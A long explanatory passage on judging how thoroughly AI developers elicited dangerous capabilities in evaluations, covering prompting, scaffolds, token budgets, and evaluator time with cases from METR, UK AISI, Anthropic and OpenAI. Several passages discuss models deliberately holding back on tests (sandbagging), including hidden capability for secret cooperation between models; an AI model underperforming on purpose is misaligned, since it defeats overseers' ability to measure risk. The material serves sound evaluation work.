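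The evaluators then write a prompt, read the failed attempts and revise the prompt. One basic improvement is to ask the model to reason before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The layout of a question can also matter. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, cites a 2023 study in which small formatting changes altered the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points, though that is an extreme figure from old models. It also cites an Anthropic post in which changes such as an extra space shifted accuracy by about 5 points, which is still enough to move a model across a threshold.

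Evaluators next give the model a scaffold and tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticize each other's work.

Evaluators can also allow the model several attempts. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That figure matters only if an attacker could recognize the success. A hacker can see that a program has crashed, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. In best-of-N sampling, the evaluators generate N answers and use a scoring method to choose one, so the record should include that method.

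Fine-tuning trains the model further on the kind of task in the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations as the most widely used way to recover an ability a model is hiding. Human-written demonstrations have limits, because the best strategy for a model may differ from the best one for a person. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. A model trained to copy the humans might do worse.

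The last step is a test on tasks that the evaluators didn't use for tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they try 20 configurations on 50 questions, and that every configuration has a true success rate of 30%. If luck affects each one independently, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average, but its expected score on new questions is still 30%. Choosing a configuration by luck can weaken even a claim that a model lacks an ability, despite inflating the score, because the evaluators may have discarded a configuration that would have worked better on the real test.

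### METR's procedure and later ones

METR set out an early version of this procedure in 2024. Its guidelines have evaluators tune on one set of tasks and then test on another. The evaluators read the failures on the tuning tasks and treat them differently depending on how easy they would be to fix:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses, the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left. Evaluators should fix these even when they first appear in the final test, or else count the attempt as a success.
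- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome them on the tuning tasks but leave any that appear in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that could do harm elsewhere. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for example, and telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can patch these failures in the final test, or fix the most important ones during tuning and let the rest stand.

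The evaluators can stop tuning once they have dealt with every spurious failure and the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluators can stop after addressing the five biggest causes. They then explain in writing why the model fell short on each test attempt, and an outsider can compare the explanations with the transcripts.

The guidelines give evaluators some freedom to exclude or rerun attempts that went wrong for irrelevant reasons, but using it should not lower the total score. If the score drops significantly, someone may be trying to make the model look weak.

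METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. The three categories also require judgment. The written explanations matter because an evaluator who wants a low score can describe a fixable failure as a real one.

UK AISI developed its protocol for its own researchers. The checklist covers experimental design (a baseline, a pilot study, a planned analysis, and no leaks between tuning and test data), prompting, and building scaffolds. Researchers must report techniques that didn't help as well as those that did. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its more creative parts as evolving norms.

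NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, written by an international network of public AI institutes. It says that evaluators who refine their method should document what they changed, why, and how this affected the results. It also says that grading should stay the same for every model, but prompts and settings may need to differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. For detailed advice on testing AI agents, where the scaffold matters most, the guide refers readers to other documents.

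### What moved the CyberSecEval 2 scores

The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2, from 5% to 100%, combined several changes, and the published record is good enough to separate some of them. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, introduced the tests for Meta. The original prompt gave the model a whole program and required a single answer with no accompanying reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two of the tests with that prompt and with Naptime, a scaffold that has a debugger, a Python interpreter and a tool for browsing code. These are their scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect:

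| Test and method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold mattered much more than the extra attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored 0.20, while a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71. Every success with the original prompt was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

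The memory corruption scores show how an evaluator could stop too early in good faith. With the original prompt, the score was the same at 20 attempts as at 10, which an evaluator could mistake for the model's limit. Naptime raised the score to 0.55, so the unchanged score showed only that more attempts with that prompt were no longer helping. The scores also show why evaluators can't estimate the benefit of retries from a single attempt. If each attempt at every task had the same 26% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved about 95% of the tasks. They solved 32%, so the model must have been solving many of the same tasks each time.

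One sentence in the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Neither prompt for the buffer overflow test told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. Glazunov and Brand saw from the transcripts that this was holding the smaller models back. When they added a sentence explaining the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 Naptime attempts. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort, but somebody has to read the failed attempts to see that it is needed.

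The Naptime scaffold did not help every model. On a single attempt at the memory corruption test, it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.27 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.22 to 0.19. Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models had trouble using so many tools reliably. So a developer's statement that it used "an agentic scaffold" does not show that the scaffold improved the score.

Elicitation can also make a model look too capable. Glazunov and Brand first got a score of 0.76 from GPT-4 Turbo on memory corruption, then noticed that many of the problems had an easy, unintended solution. The 0.55 in the table comes from the corrected test. They published both sets of results and still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work.

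### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Harnesses can still change a result this much in 2026. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people needed. It doesn't test a dangerous ability, but the record is unusually detailed.

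ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same Standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories to fit in the model's memory.

Astra's 62.7% is also a valid score, because the Standard harness is meant for comparing models when all of them get the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is the matching figure, and it is still a very large improvement.

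The 99.9% is also the best of six results, one for each level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested with the Provider Adapter. The lowest was 96.7%. The top score came from the "high" setting, while the more intensive "max" setting got 98.6%. These gaps are small and could easily be chance, so "about 98%" describes the results better than 99.9% does. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, also described the score as the most that the benchmark could measure, so a better harness or a stronger model would produce much the same score.

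If attackers could switch on the same features, the higher score would be the relevant one for assessing danger. A developer could not use the 62.7% to claim that the model falls short of, say, 80%. An attacker could also do more than the Provider Adapter allows. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and it built its own search programs and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

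A reader who knew only the reasoning setting and the cost would have mistaken the weaker test here for the more thorough one. The 62.7% run used the highest reasoning setting and cost about $26,000, while the 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The Provider Adapter still got 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read some of the attempts and saw that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model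 produced to about a sixth.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate that low score. A developer welcomes a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, and nobody has the same incentive to check whether a setting caused it. When a model scores surprisingly low on a dangerous-capability test compared with its other results, a reader should check whether the record shows a similar investigation.

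### Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page lists several failures to meet the framework's full requirements. In one, evaluators left "basic elicitation techniques" out of some tests, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling. These are standard methods that take little effort to use. Anthropic wrote that an internal report had disclosed the gaps, that it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and that it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

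Other descriptions of the same gap make it sound smaller or larger. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day, says standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance" in some evaluations. In an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that "there was significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

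The company and the employee agreed that the models were safe but disagreed, at least in tone, about how much the evaluations had missed. None of the three descriptions gives a number for this. Anthropic could have settled the question by rerunning a few of the evaluations with the missing techniques and publishing the scores with and without them.

The argument from distance was also weaker than it sounded. The old policy required evaluations to leave a buffer for models trained with six times the effective computation. Anthropic acknowledged in its review that the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic didn't name the domain, so these may not have been the evaluations with weak elicitation.

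The review also shows that finishing on time is a poor sign that an evaluation was done carefully. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation, and it judged that the extra time improved the results. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

### Which traces show effort

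A list of techniques takes a few minutes to write, whether or not anyone used them well. The traces below are more useful because at least part of each is expensive for a team that didn't do the work:

| Trace | What a good record contains | What a careless evaluator could not cheaply produce |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Each combination of prompt, tools and scaffold, including those that failed | Results and transcripts for the failed configurations |
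| Staff time | Hours worked, by whom and on what | Dated changes to prompts and code that account for the hours |
| Score after each round of tuning | What changed, why, and the score before and after | Reasons for each change that match the failures in earlier transcripts |
| Results with each technique removed | A score without the debugger, without retries, and so on | A separate run of the test for each technique |
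| Comparison with a public scaffold | The same model's score in a scaffold that anyone can use | A score that holds up when outsiders with access to the model repeat it |
| Separate tuning and test tasks | Which tasks served which purpose, and the score on each set | A second set of suitable tasks that nobody had tuned on |

Staff time is the weakest of these on its own, because anyone can write down a total and a team can spend months improving the wrong thing. It is most useful when it is very low. If a developer reports that one engineer spent two days on a test, the reader learns that the test received little effort, and the developer had little reason to invent that figure.

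Scores from each round show whether the evaluators stopped while they were still making progress. Glazunov and Brand's results were still improving when they stopped. On the original memory corruption test, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.60 with 20 attempts to 0.68 with 40. Letting it take 32 steps per attempt instead of 16 raised the 20-attempt score to 0.76. They wrote that they hadn't searched extensively for the best settings, so a reader can treat these scores as minimums. Scores that have leveled off are more reassuring, but only if the evaluators also tried different kinds of technique.

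Removing techniques one at a time shows which ones affected the score. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes a contest on ARC-AGI-3 in which one entrant got their best run with all the extra machinery they had added switched off. Someone who read only a description of the entry's features would have greatly overestimated how much of the effort was useful. The same entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard, a problem that separate test tasks can expose.

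According to METR's guidelines, a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks may mean that the evaluators have fitted their scaffold too closely to the tuning tasks. The guidelines recommend also trying a less specialized scaffold on the test tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on the tuning tasks and 35% on the test tasks, and the threshold is 40%. The developer shouldn't claim that the model is below the threshold before trying the less specialized scaffold, because the model might score higher with it.

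Readers can use a public scaffold's score as a minimum standard for a developer's own scaffold. OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, reports coding results from Agentless, which anyone could run. If a developer's private scaffold scores higher than the public one, the reader can at least rule out the worst neglect. If it scores lower, the developer should use the public result. Many dangerous abilities have no public scaffold, and for those the most a developer can do is publish results from a simple one of its own.

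### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can always try another prompt, so no record can show that they have tried everything. METR acknowledged in its guidelines that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large improvement within a week. It therefore asked evaluators to declare only that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. An incompetent team could honestly sign that declaration because it wouldn't know what it had missed. To check for this, METR suggested having a second team try to beat the score.

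When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators can reasonably stop once they outdo the attackers at drawing out the capability, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Redwood Research calls this "human-bounding elicitation" and gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

UK AISI compares attackers by their elicitation skill, subject knowledge, and computing resources. A developer can do the same in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework that requires elicitation to reflect the resources available to the actors in each threat model. The paper gives the framework 75% on that point, with more detail needed on what resources the developer assumes attackers would have and how much computation it would spend on fine-tuning.

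With those details, a reader can roughly compare the evaluators' effort with the attacker's. Suppose the developer is worried about a criminal group with five skilled members and six months, which is 30 person-months of work. If two engineers worked on elicitation for two weeks, they put in about one person-month. The engineers may have had advantages that made up for the difference, such as a model without refusals and the ability to fine-tune it, but the developer has to argue that they did. If the developer never says which attacker it is worried about, the reader can't make the comparison.

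The more users a model has, the harder it is for evaluators to draw out every capability those users could, because only one user has to find a trick the evaluators missed. If 10,000 people try and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, about ten will find it, and any of them can publish it. Redwood Research doubts that a developer's evaluators could ever stand in for the whole machine learning research community. It proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works while the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can still add safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs a wider safety margin from the start.

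For a model acting on its own, with no attacker whose effort they can match, evaluators need what Redwood Research calls "generalization-bounding elicitation". This is meant to set an upper bound on how dangerous the model could become if something in real use triggered behavior that the test did not. The evaluators might fine-tune the model on a dangerous task to stop it from holding back, then measure how well it does on similar tasks.

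Fine-tuning to draw out a capability requires a difficult choice of training tasks. If they are too close to the test tasks, fine-tuning may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it had. If they are too different, the model may try hard in training and still hold back on the test. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing, where one of the test tasks is secret cooperation between models. If a model held back only on that task, training would have had nothing to correct, and a low score on the task would be weak evidence that the model couldn't do it. A record of fine-tuning is much more useful if it explains how the training and test tasks differ, and why a model that held back on one set would also have held back on the other.

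## Judging whether the model was given enough computation

An evaluator can choose good prompts and tools and still stop each attempt too soon. Testers have to stop somewhere, because a model that gets stuck could otherwise keep spending money indefinitely. They use four kinds of limit, often in combination:

- A token limit, or token budget, counts text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.
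- A turn limit restricts the number of steps, usually one action and its result.
- A time limit restricts how long the attempt lasts, so a slow server uses up part of the allowance.
- A cost limit restricts the money spent on one attempt.

Token counts rise quickly because an agent usually rereads its history at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 50 steps use about 5 million tokens even if the agent writes very little. The count also depends on the scaffold. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, the interface it had to use made its scaffold consume more tokens per action, so METR raised the token budget to 32 million. The same budget may therefore allow much less work in one scaffold than in another.

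A model that is still working when it reaches a limit scores zero, just like a model that is stuck. This affects the longest tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve them. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but a reader can use it as a quick check. For example, a budget of 1 million tokens is probably too small for a task that would take an expert a day. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated network attack, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

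### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, published results from tests with unusually high limits. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. UK AISI cautioned that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

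UK AISI researchers then extended this work beyond cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also included existing results from two UK AISI cyber tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

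Each model made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens. On the five main benchmarks, when an attempt's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (context compaction). The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, it received either feedback on whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it earned) or only confirmation that the answer had been saved, depending on the condition. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer. The cyber tests used a similar procedure, always with feedback.

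This table gives the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found over typical published budgets. The last column, a further calculation, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
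| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

Scores on HealthBench hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. TerminalBench scores also gained little, but its budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. For benchmarks with a range of published budgets, the researchers measured the gain from the top of the range. UK AISI's summary of the same research starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. To interpret a claim that more computation added little, a reader therefore needs to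 know how large the starting budget was.

The FrontierMath gain is a rough figure because the study used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by about 8 percentage points. The cyber results are firmer evidence that more computation helps, because all ten models tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

In all these scores, the model gets credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points if the model was told whether it was right and 9 points if it was not. The score with feedback is closer to what a hacker could achieve, while the score without it is closer to what a novice could achieve with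 an untested laboratory protocol.

### How a budget can hide a crossed threshold

UK AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose a developer has set its danger threshold at 20%. Suppose also that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, which is roughly what UK AISI observed on its cyber tasks. Each doubling then adds

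(30 − 5) ÷ log₂(50 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.4 points.

Getting from 5% to 20% takes 15 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.8 doublings, so the model crosses the threshold at

2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens.

An evaluation limited to 10 million tokens would report 17.5%, and the developer would classify the model as below the threshold. This could happen even if the evaluators used the right model, a sound test and an excellent scaffold. Extra attempts wouldn't reveal the problem. With 100 attempts, the standard error is about 4 points, which should make the developer cautious about a score so close to 20%. With 10,000 attempts, the developer would be almost certain of the 17.5% but still wrong about what the model can do with 14 million tokens.

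The effect on estimates of task length is even larger. UK AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the strongest models complete 80% of the time. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget, so a limit that was adequate for one model may be too low for its successor. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Using fewer tokens per task contributed less. A developer that keeps the same budget for years to compare models fairly can underestimate each new model by more than the last.

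### Checking whether the budget was large enough

A reader should first look for the limits on tokens, time and turns. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn limit. When a source gives no limit, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluators set none or didn't report it.

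The next figure to find is the share of attempts that ended because they reached a limit. It puts a ceiling on how much a larger budget could have helped:

highest possible score with a larger budget = score + share of attempts that failed at the limit

On TerminalBench with feedback, models solved the task in 65.8% of attempts and ran out of tokens in another 13.2%. The rest ended because the model was repeating itself. More tokens could therefore have raised the score to 79.0% at most, if everything else stayed the same. If a developer reports a score of 17.5% against a threshold of 20%, and only 1% of attempts ran out of tokens, more tokens could have raised the score to 18.5% at most, which is still below the threshold. If 40% of attempts ran out, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold.

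A token limit can be too low even for attempts that never reach it, if the model knows that its budget is running out. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR saw some models' scores jump near the end of the budget because the models had received a reminder to submit. A model that rushes to submit an unfinished answer just before the limit has also run short of tokens, but the log will show a normal submission, so a reader should count these attempts along with those that hit the limit.

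The most informative record is a curve of success against tokens. In a 2026 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, proposed making such curves standard. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety. He also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. UK AISI also recommends reporting curves.

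The first part of Brown's proposal takes little extra work. Evaluators who have run long attempts and logged when each one succeeded can calculate the score at any smaller budget by counting every attempt unfinished at that point as a failure. The result is approximate, because a model told it has 50 million tokens may explore for longer than one told it has 5 million. Its score at the 5-million mark may therefore be lower than a separate test with that budget would give. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents' ability, METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored. METR also says that a single score is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a low budget.

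### When a flat curve is misleading

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having reached a plateau if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. They measure this over the last doubling of tokens, where the threshold is equivalent to a gain of less than 0.3 points. The model in UK AISI's illustration gains 5.4 points per doubling, so it is far from a plateau.

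This rule works well only with many attempts. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts per condition, so one success is worth 1.7 percentage points. A single success in the second half of the budget makes the curve count as still rising. If there are none, the true gain over that half could still be as high as 5 points.

A curve can also flatten because the attempts hit some other limit. Suppose an evaluator sets a budget of 50 million tokens and a limit of 100 turns, and each turn uses about 50,000 tokens. Every attempt will end by about 5 million tokens, and the curve will be flat from there to 50 million. The evaluator can truthfully report the 50 million token budget even though no attempt came close to using it. A reader can catch this by checking why the attempts ended, or how many were still running at each point on the curve.

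Poor handling of a long history has a similar effect. Once the history no longer fits in the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), a simple scaffold may end the attempt or drop the oldest messages, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model keeps repeating a mistake it has forgotten, extra tokens don't help, but compaction (replacing older messages with a summary) might.

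How evaluators divide the computation matters too. On HealthBench, one long attempt with 10 million tokens scored 0.50. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same 10 million among ten shorter attempts and counted only the best, the score was 0.78. The flat HealthBench curve shows that longer attempts didn't help, but extra computation could still help someone who can recognize the best of ten answers.

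Results on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro do not support replacing a few long attempts with many short ones. Splitting the budget helped only near the top of the tested range, by 3 to 6 points on average. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Even a real plateau can mean different things depending on the score at which it occurs. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both leveled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

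### Evidence that some tasks stop benefiting

Larger token budgets don't always raise a model's measured performance. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own coding scaffold with 8 million tokens per attempt. The performance curve had not clearly leveled off, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. A reader should hope to find this kind of check, published with its result. METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

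Both results concern models from late 2025 on METR's own software tasks. Models can make use of far more computation on larger software projects. UK AISI cites a recent model that used as many as 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

According to UK AISI, more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. If so, small computation budgets are most likely to give misleading results in cybersecurity and AI research, and less likely to do so in written tests of medical or biological knowledge. For written tests, I would treat this only as a starting guess, because models took Humanity's Last Exam without tools and their scores still rose by about 12 points with more computation.

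### What an adequate budget costs

Cost is a weak reason for setting a small token budget on short cyber tasks. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Raising the budget to capture every remaining point would be much more expensive. If the model in UK AISI's illustration kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling of tokens, it would need about 660 million tokens to get from 30% to 50%, and each attempt would cost roughly $130. Evaluators can save money by continuing only the attempts that ran out of tokens. UK AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

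Time before release can be scarcer than money. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but they can't make one long attempt finish sooner. If each attempt takes two days, a team with 18 days has time for at most nine rounds of testing, reading the failures and trying again. A developer with that deadline can still report honestly by limiting its claim to the amount of computation it tested with.

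To decide how much computation is realistic for an attacker, a reader needs to know what a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224, which many criminals could afford. The measure is more useful for attackers who can keep trying against many targets than for a spy who has one chance to enter a guarded network unnoticed.

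Low success rates make these cost estimates very uncertain. If the 1.7% success rate came from one success in 60 attempts, the 95% interval for the cost of a success would run from about $43 to $9,000.

For a task that the model never solved, Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. A reader can turn that figure into a rough minimum with the same rule as for faultless transcripts. After *n* failures the upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so

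expected cost per success ≥ total spent ÷ 3.

If evaluators spent $10,000 on at least 30 independent attempts and none succeeded, an attacker using the same setup should expect to pay at least about $3,300 per success. If the evaluators spent $60, that minimum is $20, and the failure is weak evidence about whether an attacker could afford to succeed.

UK AISI and Irregular also suggest calculating the tokens used per success at several budgets and finding the budget where that number is lowest, since beyond it extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but the resulting budget can be too small for ruling out a capability. In UK AISI's illustration, the model scores 5% with a 2-million-token limit and 30% with a 50-million-token limit. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million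 at the higher one. The lower limit therefore uses fewer tokens per success, but retrying at that limit might never solve the harder tasks that account for the other 25 points.

A large token count can also be a modest budget for the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends comparing an AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. An agent that spends $60 on work that would take an expert 14 hours has used many tokens, but it has cost far less than the expert would.

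Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly. A developer's claim that an attack is too expensive to worry about may therefore stop being true while the model is still in use. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost at new prices.

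## Judging the evaluators: skill, time, access and known-answer tests

A large token budget helps only if the people running the test can tell whether an attempt failed because the test was broken or because the model couldn't do the task. System cards often describe these people only as "experts" or "external testers". A reader also needs to know what they know about the hazard, how good they are at eliciting a model's capabilities, how much time and access they had, and what they stood to lose from an unwelcome finding.

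Knowledge of the hazard and skill at elicitation prevent different mistakes. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work and which steps a novice would fail at. An engineer without that training may accept a fluent but useless protocol, or design a proxy task that a real attacker could skip. But the virologist may not notice that the scaffold cut the model's answer short, and may record that the model lacked the knowledge.

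Knowledge of the hazard also helps less once models outperform the experts. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. An expert who would get most of those questions wrong may struggle to grade the model's answer to a new question with no answer key. Experts are still useful because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. But a record of manual testing should include how they checked the answers, such as against published protocols or by having a second expert grade blind.

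### What a record should state about the evaluators

*Audit Cards* proposes a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 people who work on evaluations. Three of the template's six headings cover who the evaluators are, what access and resources they had, and the integrity of the process. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

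The researchers then checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organizations. The table below lists the researchers' findings under the four things a reader needs to know.

| What the reader needs to know | What the record should state | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazard | Relevant expertise and accreditations | 12 of 20 |
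| Skill at elicitation | Background, including a track record of running evaluations | 3 of 20 |
| Time and access | Level of model access, whether safeguards were on, computation, time and funding | 7 of 20 |
| Stake in the result | How the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and on what terms | 3 of 20 |

The match is loose for elicitation because the template has no separate entry for it. A developer could list biology doctorates under "expertise" without revealing whether anyone on the team had ever tuned a scaffold. The figure for stakes overstates how much was disclosed about evaluators, because the few reports that gave contract details mostly gave them for the people who supplied human baseline scores.

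These counts measure disclosure, not quality. A report that stated there was no review process and justified the decision would have received full marks on that point. The sample is also old enough that practice may have improved since.

Some omissions have ordinary causes. One interviewee said writers run short of time or believe the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. Others said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. That may work for insiders, since the field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the report. Evaluators who want privacy can describe their team's experience as a whole without naming anyone.

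### How much time they had

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented case of a short testing window. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio uses to review its own work. The case doesn't seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

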